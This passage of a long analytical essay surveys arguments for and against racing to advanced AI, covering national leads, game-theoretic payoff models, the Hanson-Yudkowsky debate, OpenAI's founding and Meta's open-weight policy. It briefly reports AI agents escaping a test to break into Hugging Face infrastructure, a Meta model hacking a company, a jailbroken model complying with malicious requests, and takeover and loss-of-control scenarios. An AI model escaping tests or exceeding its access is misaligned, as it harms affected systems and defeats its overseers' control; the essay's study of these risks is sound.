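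Official and semi-official bodies made the same argument within weeks. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. In December *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) urged the United States to work with its allies to secure a democratic advantage in the most advanced AI. In January Amodei (2025) told the incoming Trump administration in the Wall Street Journal that it could give the free world a historic advantage. The White House published its AI Action Plan that July. In *China's AI runs on American chips*, Rodriguez points to the plan's title, "Winning the Race", and quotes Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, who thought every month counted because the United States was only six to nine months ahead.

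Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the fullest recent statement of this case, describes two futures. In the first, the United States tightens its controls on chips, stops Chinese companies from distilling American models, and speeds up the use of AI in democracies, which gives it a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. In the second, it does none of this, and China catches up or overtakes it. Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI may remove that limit.

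Supporters of the national version of this argument disagree about whether anyone can win. Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finishing line, and expects a continuing contest for advantage. Trump talks as though there is a finishing line. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters in Ireland on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for slower development. The next day Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) adds that he thought winning would itself help address the risks, though he acknowledged that some regulation is needed. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, feared that the country would lose to China if Congress rushed to regulate AI.

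Later that month the administration also talked of some restraint. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead the American side of a dialogue with China about AI, according to the Center for American Progress. On 29 September Trump and six executives, including Amodei, signed a voluntary agreement on safety checks inside the companies. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* reports that Trump had said earlier that day that the country should not "stifle" the technology.

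People can accept the argument for a careful company without accepting the one for a democracy, or the other way round. Someone might think Anthropic is more careful than its American competitors and still doubt that beating China matters much. Sacks holds roughly the reverse. When Amodei and Altman asked for a slowdown, he told them to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission. He also suspected them of fearing lawsuits. In its strongest form, the national argument would even end the careful company's lead, because a government project would absorb the company.

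In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, work out what such a project would have to achieve. They base their scenario on Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's writing, though they warn that they may have misread vague passages. The government would have to stay ahead of other countries, keep advanced AI from terrorists, avoid a war, get past any limits in hardware or software, avoid building a misaligned system, turn its lead into a decisive advantage, and prevent anyone from using the project to seize power at home. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of loss of control, war and lasting bad government as high, and only the risk of misuse as low. Anthropic asks for less, since a lead of a year or two does not require control over everyone else's AI, but it would still have to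 do most of these things.

### What the lead is for

Anthropic argues that the political systems in which the most advanced AI appears will shape the rules for its use. A leading democracy could set rules that protect citizens, whereas a leading dictatorship would spread tools of control, as China already does by exporting surveillance technology. The leader's influence depends on other countries adopting its technology, so Anthropic treats adoption at home and sales abroad as separate fronts in the competition. It concedes that China could make up for slightly weaker models by putting them to use faster and selling them more cheaply.

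A lead also improves security. Anthropic's example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. Anthropic gave it to selected partners in April 2026, and the makers of the Firefox browser then fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. This kind of defensive head start requires a lead of months at most. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese state could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

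Supporters also argue that a lead would strengthen the leader's position in negotiations. Anthropic believes that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed while the United States has a large advantage. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also want to extend the American lead to gain leverage and time to manage the risks.

Beijing's reaction suggests that the leverage may be smaller than supporters of an American lead hope. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that when Amodei asked for Chinese cooperation and continued chip controls in the same essay, the state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation would look like if the United States also restricts China's access to computing power. China's security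 minister, Chen Yixin, warned of AI in the hands of "hostile forces" and of American models that can find weaknesses in Chinese infrastructure. He and Anthropic fear many of the same things from a rival's lead. A weaker party with such fears may accept terms or devote all its resources to catching up.

The argument most directly related to safety is that a lead gives developers time to address risks. Anthropic argues that if Chinese companies are close behind American ones, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Aschenbrenner made the same point in 2024, arguing that a lead of a year or two would let the United States stop and solve a safety problem, while a lead of a month or two would not. On this view, whoever is ahead must be willing to give up some of the lead for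 safety.

Finally, the leader could share the benefits with those who join it. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wanted the democratic coalition to offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support, until its remaining adversaries were better off joining than resisting. Aschenbrenner proposed something similar for the peaceful uses of superintelligence. If the leader makes such offers early and cannot easily withdraw them, others do not have to trust its good intentions, but offers it can withdraw at will mainly give it another way to pressure them.

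### If we don't, someone else will

Both versions rely on the thought that staying out would only hand the future to somebody worse. A short formula shows when that is true. Let *p* be the chance that the careful party wins a race, *a* the chance of a good outcome if it wins, and *b* the chance of a good outcome if its rival wins. Racing then leads to a good outcome with probability

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

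and abstaining does so with probability *c*. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Case | *p* | *a* | *b* | Racing | Abstaining (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haste does no harm | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Haste lowers *a* and *b* by 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| The same, but others race just as hard without the careful party | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Haste does harm, but the careful party's example raises *b* by 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

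In the first case, racing is better by only 0.02. Haste that lowers *a* and *b* equally lowers the value of racing by the same amount, so a little haste makes abstaining better. A higher chance of winning could make up for this. Racing and abstaining are equally good when *p* = (*c* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*), which is 0.5 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. With these invented numbers, losing five points of safety raises the chance of winning that the careful party needs to break even from 50% to 75%.

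People who say that abstaining is pointless have the third case in mind. *b* and *c* are easy to confuse because somebody else may build the AI in both, but *b* describes a rival that has just won a race, while *c* describes a world with one fewer competitor, in which the rival might take more time or governments might find it easier to agree on limits. If staying out changes nothing, then *c* equals *b*, and racing is better whatever the odds of winning, as long as the careful party is more likely than its rival to produce a good outcome. Much of the dispute is therefore about how others would respond to restraint.

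The last case represents Amodei's version of the argument for a company. If a careful company improves its rivals' behaviour enough, it can do good without winning, so even a small *p* might justify taking part. That depends on whether the benefit of its example outweighs the harm from the acceleration it causes, and nobody has measured either.

Some evidence suggests that *a* is higher than *b*, at least for the United States and China. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese companies had published any results of safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test that used a common method of getting round safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures concern misuse by customers and are weak evidence about which side would keep control of a superintelligence. People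 who think neither side would keep control have less reason to care who wins. Barnett and Scher regard loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon. If *a* were 0.10 and *b* 0.05, winning for certain would raise the chance of a good outcome by only five percentage points.

The estimates also tend to come from people who hope to win. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that AI companies promoted the idea of a race with China because it serves them. It opens with Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, who took out a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Trump's 2025 inauguration to tell him that America must win the "AI War". A self-interested argument can be correct, but a company will probably not give a low estimate of its own *a*.

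### What Amodei has kept and what he has changed

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz summarised Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, as ruling out doing very much to slow AI down because others would go ahead regardless. He took the essay to affirm Anthropic's commitment to racing. By September, Amodei wanted companies to improve their models more slowly.

Amodei's two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a group of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test in July. Business Standard reports that the agents gained unintended access to the internet during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

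Amodei does not think he was wrong to oppose a pause in 2023. The models of that time could not deceive people or act on their own to any serious degree, and he compares using them to study alignment with studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that today's models can teach researchers a great deal, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. This defence assumes that researchers can't prepare usefully until the dangerous systems are nearly here. Karnofsky made the same point when he criticized the Singularity Institute in 2011.

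Amodei still holds most of his older position. He says that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world, and he wants to deny China the best chips and the machines for making them. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build it first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes AI can be built safely or how he would find out if he were wrong. Mowshowitz also asks whether Amodei would favour a pause that included everyone, even China. Such a pause would address only the first of Amodei's three reasons, the concern about authoritarian states.

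Amodei has mainly changed what he wants to do with the lead. He argues that democracies can slow down by as much as they are ahead, but that Chinese projects will overtake them if they slow down by more. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible, so that democracies can slow down for longer. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six or seven months behind, which is well short of the extra year or two he hopes for, so either the lead has to grow or China has to slow down as well. The same article argues that a slower America would slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies rely on following American ones.

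The leader may also never feel far enough ahead to use its lead for safety. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes a visit to Washington during which several people said that the United States would be more comfortable slowing down if it were further ahead. When Qian asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Chinese models had trailed in evaluations throughout the previous year, yet Americans still described China as catching up.

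## The case that racing defeats its own purpose

*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) explains why Yudkowsky stopped arguing that if he slowed down to make AI friendly, projects that cared nothing for safety would get there first. He had made this argument when he was planning to build AI before nanotechnology could destroy the world.

In late 2002 he reviewed the designs he had proposed in 1997 and realised that, so far as they made sense at all, they would have killed everyone. His arguments for full speed had always allowed for a fundamental mistake, but he had never felt that he could really make one. He suspected that other AI researchers, like him, could easily picture a rival beating them to the discovery but not their own error killing six billion people. He now saw that he was "not being graded on a curve", since even the best available project could kill everyone.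 In the formula from the previous section, he had been focusing on *p*, the chance of winning, when *a*, the chance that his winning would turn out well, was close to zero.

One reader objected under the post that making an AI friendly would probably take longer than building the first powerful one, so anyone who prioritized safety was unlikely to finish first. Another reader replied to Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, that beating other projects matters only if you can offer a better outcome than those projects can. That is a good reason for a careful team not to launch a system it doesn't understand, but it doesn't stop a careless team from launching one, and most later disagreement about racing comes back to that problem.

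### If superintelligence is decisive

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply similar reasoning to states. They assume, as supporters of an American race do, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that under these assumptions a racing state would face three dangers, any of which could ruin it.

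The first risk is war. An advantage over a nuclear power is decisive only if it cancels that power's ability to retaliate. A rival that sees a project close to achieving this therefore has a reason to attack before it loses its deterrent. Katzke and Futerman think it might choose a limited attack on data centres and chip factories, using hacking or conventional weapons, and hope that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons.

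They consider three ways for the leader to escape this. The rival might not have noticed how important superintelligence is, but then it isn't racing, so the leader doesn't need to race either. The leader might keep its project secret, but it would struggle to hide the construction, the electricity use and the movements of researchers. Or the rival might hold off because it still expects to win, but then the race is very close, and the leader has none of the spare time that Aschenbrenner wanted to spend on safety. Good security doesn't help much either. If spies can steal the model weights, the lead disappears, and if they can't, the rival's only remaining option is force.

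Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure that a rival would attack. Policymakers have never seen a superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government bombing a nuclear power over apparently harmless computers. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and clear signs of an intelligence explosion could alarm a rival just as much. If policymakers do dismiss superintelligence, Katzke and Futerman have overstated the danger of a deliberate first strike, but those policymakers would also have no reason to race towards it.

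Rendall and colleagues also describe how a war could start without such foresight. Governments can count a rival's missiles but not its AI capabilities, so both sides might enter a crisis believing they are stronger. Hackers might have compromised one side's forces without its knowledge. A weaker nuclear power might let machines decide when to launch, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this.

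Katzke and Futerman's second danger is loss of control. They take no position on how likely it is in general, but argue that it is worse and more likely if the assumption of a decisive advantage is correct. A system that could defeat every army could also defeat the state that built it. A decisive advantage also probably requires a sudden jump in capability, because other states would keep up or intervene if AI improved gradually. After such a jump, control methods that worked on weaker systems might fail, with little time to invent new ones.

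The third danger is to the winner's own political system. The few people in charge of the superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as well as over foreigners, which would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman want the superintelligence to refuse unconstitutional orders, as a good soldier should. But deciding which principles should override its operators' orders would require public debate, and a project racing to build it would work fast and in secret.

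A government that doubts it would lose control of superintelligence can accept much of this argument and still build it. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise. If the United States considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, it will build. Katzke and Futerman reply that it would still prefer that neither country did. On their numbers, it should hold back once it can get the chance of China building superintelligence below 10%. But if it thought the risk of losing control was only 1%, it would need to be 99% sure that China wouldn't build, and inspectors could hardly provide that assurance.

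Such a government would still have to worry about war. A rival that shared its confidence would expect the superintelligence to obey Washington, and would have good reason to fear that. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that evidence against an AI takeover might make catastrophic misuse more likely. The danger of a coup may influence the decision less, because the officials who decide whether to race may expect to hold the power themselves.

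### If it is not decisive

The other half of the dilemma is that if superintelligence would not be decisive, the race is not worth its risks. Katzke and Futerman mostly leave this implicit, but Mateusz makes it explicit in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, written for Convergence Analysis, where Katzke also works. If neither side got ahead, he expects something like the Cold War, with proxy wars and with AI dangerously close to nuclear weapons.

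Mateusz argues that racing for an advantage in AI is pointless if the United States is unwilling to use it. A moderate lead might let the country bargain harder, or win a war with heavy losses. But the United States did not attack Moscow in the 1950s or Pyongyang in the early 2000s, when it was far stronger than either. Hacking would be less drastic, but Stuxnet, the computer worm used against Iran, took years to prepare, and China would be a harder target.

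That conclusion follows only if the purpose of a lead is coercion. Anthropic also wants a lead to set rules and repair software, neither of which involves attacking China. A moderate lead should frighten a rival less than a decisive one, because the rival can expect to catch up. So this half of the dilemma depends on whether the benefits of a moderate lead outweigh the extra danger from hurrying, and Mateusz counts only some of those benefits.

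Katzke and Futerman allow for this reply. They say that most American policymakers want to keep a general technological advantage over China, and that this need not include a race to superintelligence. They are therefore arguing against Aschenbrenner and the proposal for a new Manhattan Project more than against everyone who wants the United States to stay ahead.

The two aims may be hard to tell apart in practice, because the same data centres and training runs could serve either one. A worried rival can see data centres being built without knowing what the builder intends. If Amodei is right that AI is already speeding up AI research, a company that only wants to stay a year ahead might start an intelligence explosion anyway.

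### Two assumptions under attack

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute only two of the four assumptions they attribute to supporters of racing: that sole control of AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage, and that a rival is racing or is likely to. So a critic can oppose racing without thinking that AI is overhyped or that Chinese domination would be harmless.

Before disputing these, they argue that racing is a bad bet even if all four are true. They list five routes to catastrophe:

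- a misaligned AI takes over;
- the people who control an aligned AI misuse it;
- a country goes to war to stop a rival from building AGI;
- one disruption after another wears society down until it collapses;
- people gradually hand power to AI systems that each do as they are told.

Supporters of racing usually rely on technical alignment research to make AI safe, but that research alone would prevent only the first of these. Preventing the others also requires laws, treaties and public debate, which take time however fast AI improves.

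Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also suspect that racing harms alignment research. Much safety work consists of tests that reveal when a system has become too dangerous, and the results are of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop. They also respond to the argument that slower progress in AI would slow safety research. If racing makes development twice as fast, they reply, researchers have only half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it, and they lose more when that generation has more to teach them.

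They suggest that being one step ahead might never be enough for a decisive advantage. A country might need AI at level 30 while its rivals were still at level 15, which is hard to achieve if the rivals can steal its models or sabotage its data centres. An intelligence explosion could open a gap that large, but it would also make loss of control more likely, and if control were lost, no country would have the advantage.

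Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that nobody was yet racing to AGI in their sense. Governments were investing little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between leading labs and countries, and many of the best models were open-weight. Racing could therefore turn a country that wasn't racing into a competitor. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still saw no clear sign that China was racing to superintelligence, at least in public. They also doubt that the United States has raced consistently, since it has allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. A country that follows closely can still overtake the leader, whether or not it set out to win.

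Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise their case by changing the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. Only the order of the numbers matters:

| Result for one country | Case for racing | Risks added | Decisive advantage doubted | Cooperation added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

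The last change matters most because only then does holding back become the better choice against a restrained rival. In the third column of numbers, a country that races does as well as one that holds back if its rival also holds back (3 against 3), and better if its rival races (1 against 0). The last change raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, on the grounds that cooperation reduces the risks further. A government that did not expect cooperation to reduce the risks further could accept all the other arguments and still race.

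They mention in a footnote that human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival. If so, the payoff for "both race" could fall below zero, and in the last column a country would do better to hold back whatever its rival did. They don't include this in their numbers, and they take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They think that case is unrealistic, partly because holding back makes a rival less likely to race.

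### When the prize may be fatal

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI at the research group AI Impacts, had already questioned whether the payoffs are those of an arms race. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, imagines two players who each own ten units of wealth. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. She then adds a chance that building destroys everything both players own:

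| Result for one player | No chance of destruction | 50% chance | Certain destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| It builds alone | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |
| Only its rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |

The first column shows an ordinary arms race, in which building is always better. The last column shows what Grace calls a suicide race, in which building is always worse. The middle column is the average of the two, and in that case each player does best by copying the other.

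With her numbers, the chance of destruction, *d*, determines which game the two sides are playing. If the rival holds back, building is worth 9 − 20*d*, which beats holding back only when *d* is below 45%. If the rival builds, building is worth −1 − 10*d* and holding back is worth −10, so building is better until *d* reaches 90%. Between 45% and 90%, each side does better by making the same choice as its rival.

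A player usually can't be certain what the rival will do. Suppose the chance of destruction is 50% and the rival builds with probability *r*. Holding back is then worth −10*r* on average and building is worth −1 − 5*r*, so holding back is better only if *r* is below 20%. Someone can therefore agree with Grace that this is not an arms race, believe that building has a 50% chance of destroying everything, and still build unless they are more than 80% sure that the rival will hold back. Grace recognises this difficulty and says that holding back makes most sense for a player who is also talking to the other side.

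*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) quotes Hunter Ash, an online commentator, who objects that superintelligence is unlike nuclear weapons. He argues that a country can build a bomb without firing it, but building a superintelligence is the same act as "firing" it, so a country that didn't build one would have nothing to retaliate with. He thinks restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%.

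The philosophy teacher who wrote the post replies that the threshold depends on how bad doom is compared with how good winning is. If *W* is how good winning is and *D* is how bad doom is, building AI while a rival holds back is worthwhile only if the chance of doom is below *W* / (*W* + *D*). The threshold is 50% if the two are equal, as Ash seems to assume, but 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, so *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* concludes that those two, at least, should think an agreement is possible.

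Whether racing is rational depends on whose values go into the formula, so a race could be rational for the people running it but a terrible bet for everyone else. A reader of the post pointed out that, for someone in power today, superintelligence could make the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever. Such a person might think winning would be as good as doom would be bad. Grace had described a similar problem in a 2023 article for Time. Whether Meta beats Microsoft may hardly matter to most people, but it can matter a great deal to the researchers and investors who want money and fame.

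Companies that race could also be wrong about their own interests. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares AI developers to rival cities that each hurry to drag a wooden horse through the gates. The horses may contain treasure or enemy soldiers, and seeing another city pull one in is no reason to want a bigger one. She wants people to stop assuming that racing must be good for companies because they are doing it.

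### If the careless carry on

None of this stops a careless developer who has misjudged the odds. Rendall and colleagues cite a survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries in 2020, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. They warn of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious of many actors decides what happens to all of them. A supporter of building first can accept this and argue that it is why a careful group must win.

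Aschenbrenner hoped that the United States, once safely ahead, would set up an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues reply that he seems to assume China would not attack first, and that the United States could then either frighten China's leaders into accepting the regime or overthrow them with tolerable losses. He also assumes that an American government would want to use its lead to improve safety. Rendall and colleagues see little sign of this in the Trump administration, though it did sign the voluntary agreement on safety checks in September.

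Grace suggests that a careful developer could protect people better by giving up the race and working on safety for everyone. This holds in one of her models even though the conditions seem to favor racing. In that model, unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival puts all its effort into speed. The careful developer can keep a 50% chance of finishing first by neglecting safety, or give up that chance by working only on safety. Grace assumes that the rival gets half the benefit of the careful developer's safety work. On her numbers, the careful developer should put everything into safety, because making the likely winner half as safe as it could be is better than an even chance of winning with no safety at all.

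Grace admits that the rival might ignore the research, or have worse values even if it kept control of its AI. Rendall and colleagues are more hopeful, because no state wants another to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about the devices it used to stop unauthorised people from firing nuclear weapons. A rival will probably adopt safety methods that require little sacrifice, as those devices did, but it may refuse any that slow it down.

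Her model also requires the careful side to do useful safety research without being at the frontier. That would be harder if Amodei is right about how much researchers can learn from the strongest AI models.

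## The case for many holders instead of one

Some people regard the spread of powerful AI as a safeguard, while both sides of the argument about racing mostly treat it as a danger. They argue that if many people, companies and countries have AI systems of similar strength, none of them can dominate the rest. Den Otter relied on a grim version of this idea when he suggested mutual assured destruction between superhuman minds. The economist Robin Hanson offered a more peaceful version, based on how new technologies usually develop.

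### What makes one team's win lopsided

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects posts from late 2008 in which the two argued about whether a single AI project could suddenly overtake the world. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the improvements to itself until it can take over most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Despite this enormous head start, the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

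Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had only slightly sped up the making of the next tools, while an AI that redesigned itself could have a much stronger feedback loop. He imagined chip designers who run as software on their own chips. If chip speed doubles with every 18 months of the designers' working time, the first doubling takes 18 months, the second nine, and the third four and a half, so in theory infinitely many fit into three years. He did not expect this to happen, and meant only to show how much a strong feedback loop changes the growth curve. Hanson objected that the model left out what even the simplest standard models of economic growth include.

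Hanson also listed 15 factors that affect how far the best competitor finishes ahead of the others. The gap widens if competitors start with very different resources, if each win makes the next one easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It narrows if competitors need supplies from one another, if information leaks between them, and if they share standards that help them use what leaks. Competitors who own shares in each other may also mind losing less. In Hanson's view, farming and industry gave their winners a much smaller lead than earlier breakthroughs had, mainly because information had come to leak more easily. He advised anyone who feared a single dominant winner to promote whatever narrows the gap, including the leaks that would ruin a plan to build first.

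Yudkowsky accepted these factors but expected AI teams to share less than Engelbart had, because they might have different values and focus mainly on being first. He also thought AI systems would be too different to trade what they had learned. Two systems would store the concept of an apple in such incompatible forms that learning it from scratch would be easier than sharing it. Hanson answered that this describes visionaries, whereas commercial software converges on common standards. He added that loners who start from nothing rarely beat groups that share improvements. Distillation has since strengthened Hanson's case, because it works however a model stores its knowledge.

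But Hanson's safeguards, such as leaks and shared ownership, mainly help stop one team from dominating the others. They don't make any team's AI obedient. When Hanson asked Yudkowsky whether he worried more about how the winners of a race would treat the losers or about the AI rebelling against its makers, Yudkowsky chose rebellion without hesitation. Hanson thought that builders had strong reasons of their own to avoid a rebellion and that the danger lay with the few who were overconfident, while Yudkowsky thought that even well-meaning builders would fail without new mathematics.

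### OpenAI's answer to a feared monopoly

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A month later he proposed a laboratory that would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", because a distributed future seemed the safest. Under his plan, one organisation would build the technology first and then spread it among many holders. Five people, including Altman and Musk, would decide how to use it when the right use was not obvious.

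When OpenAI was announced in December 2015, its founders said they wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", according to the press release reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015). The version now on OpenAI's website (OpenAI, 2015) omits the word "safely". Brockman explained the reasoning in a draft reply to a magazine that he sent to Musk in March 2016: if many agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check.

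By then the founders had agreed among themselves that openness would be temporary. Three weeks after the announcement, a correspondent warned Musk that publishing AI research might make the world less safe. Ilya Sutskever, another founder, argued that if AI improved very suddenly and a safe system was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe one. He therefore expected OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published this exchange when Musk sued the company.

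The founders moved further from their original plan because they needed money. They realised in early 2017 that AGI would take vast computing power, and later that year they discussed creating a for-profit company. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted most of the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. Sutskever and Brockman told him that September that they had founded OpenAI to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", so it would be a bad idea to give him the power to become a dictator. The founders had joined forces to prevent a monopoly at Google, but they could not agree on who should control OpenAI, and Musk left in February 2018.

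Andrej Karpathy, who then worked for Musk at Tesla, warned in January 2018 that a laboratory which published its research but couldn't afford to compete might be helping Google for free, since Google could copy any advance and use it on a larger scale. If he was right, openness helps whoever has the most computers, which in 2018 was Google, the company OpenAI's founders wanted to restrain.

In its charter, published that April, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", but expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. It also promised that if a careful project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This would make a race less dangerous by leaving fewer independent builders, the reverse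 of what Hanson recommended.

OpenAI's leaders have returned to the language of wide distribution. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) compare AI to the arrival of electricity in rural America. NDTV summarises their plan as saying that AGI should benefit billions of people, not just a small group of companies or governments. According to heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission*, the company's 2026 principles also contain more about prosperity and who shares in it than its charter does. But people who use a model over the internet do not hold it, so most of the power stays with the company. It can prevent some misuse by refusing dangerous requests, which it could not do if it had published the weights, but it can also cut off anyone it likes.

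### What openness does to a lead

OpenAI's launch divided people who worked on AI safety. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, thought the fear of concentrated power was justified, but noted that the community disagreed about how open research should be. Bostrom (2017) gave the most thorough analysis, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. Musk had said that if everyone has AI, no small group can have an AI superpower. Bostrom agreed that openness makes a monopoly less likely, but he worried mainly about its other effects.

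If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ only in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front. Suppose a developer needs another six months to design and test controls after the rest of its AI is ready. With rivals right behind it, the developer would lose its lead by doing this work. It would also lose its lead by using a safe version of the system that ran a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. The more developers there are near the front, the more likely it is that one of them will go ahead without safeguards. Aschenbrenner and Amodei want a lead largely so that the leader has time for safety work, and openness takes that time away.

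Openness might not prevent a monopoly. Total secrecy strongly favours large groups, because each developer has to make every discovery itself. But if developers share everything, Bostrom suggests, a group's chance of adding the last missing idea is roughly proportional to its size, so a small team has a real chance. If that idea set off an intelligence explosion, the small team could take control of the future with the help of everyone else's published work.

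Bostrom also doubted that many AI systems would protect people by restraining one another. Competition among modern humans did little to protect other human species. Systems built from the same published code might all share one flaw, like den Otter's panel of Sysops. They might also interact in ways nobody intended, as simple trading programs did in the stock market's "Flash Crash" of 2010. He could imagine AI systems competing to offer people good deals, as companies do, but companies operate under a state that enforces the law. Without such a state, people might have to attach themselves to a strong power and hope it won, as small principalities did in seventeenth-century Europe.

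Bostrom saw less harm in publishing while advanced AI was still far off, since the knowledge would have spread by the time it mattered. A laboratory could then publish its work at first and stop later, as Sutskever had privately proposed. But if a laboratory can stop publishing, outsiders have no guarantee that they will share in the result. Bostrom preferred openness about safety methods, goals and governance, which doesn't give rivals the code but lets them see that they would gain from each other's success.

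### Superintelligence for everyone

Mark Zuckerberg, who heads Meta, made a public case for many holders in August 2026, days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he argues that no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, because people's values conflict. He says that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everybody had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. One person with superintelligent hacking skills could break into almost anything, but if everyone had those skills, people would repair every system. He considers it most dangerous for leading companies to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

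The courtroom example depends on a judge whom neither lawyer can overpower, the role Bostrom gave the state. The hacking example has no judge and works only if defenders fix vulnerabilities faster than attackers exploit them. As evidence that they can, Zuckerberg says companies such as Hugging Face have used open models to fix vulnerabilities during security incidents.

Meta's policy on open models has changed more than once. Fortune (2025) quotes Zuckerberg's 2024 argument that open source keeps power from being concentrated in a few companies, but by July 2025 he was saying that Meta had to be careful about what it released. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta is now publishing the weights of Muse Glimmer and has promised to release those of a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. They are the largest American open-weight models. Meta's independent directors will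 approve the safety criteria for releases.

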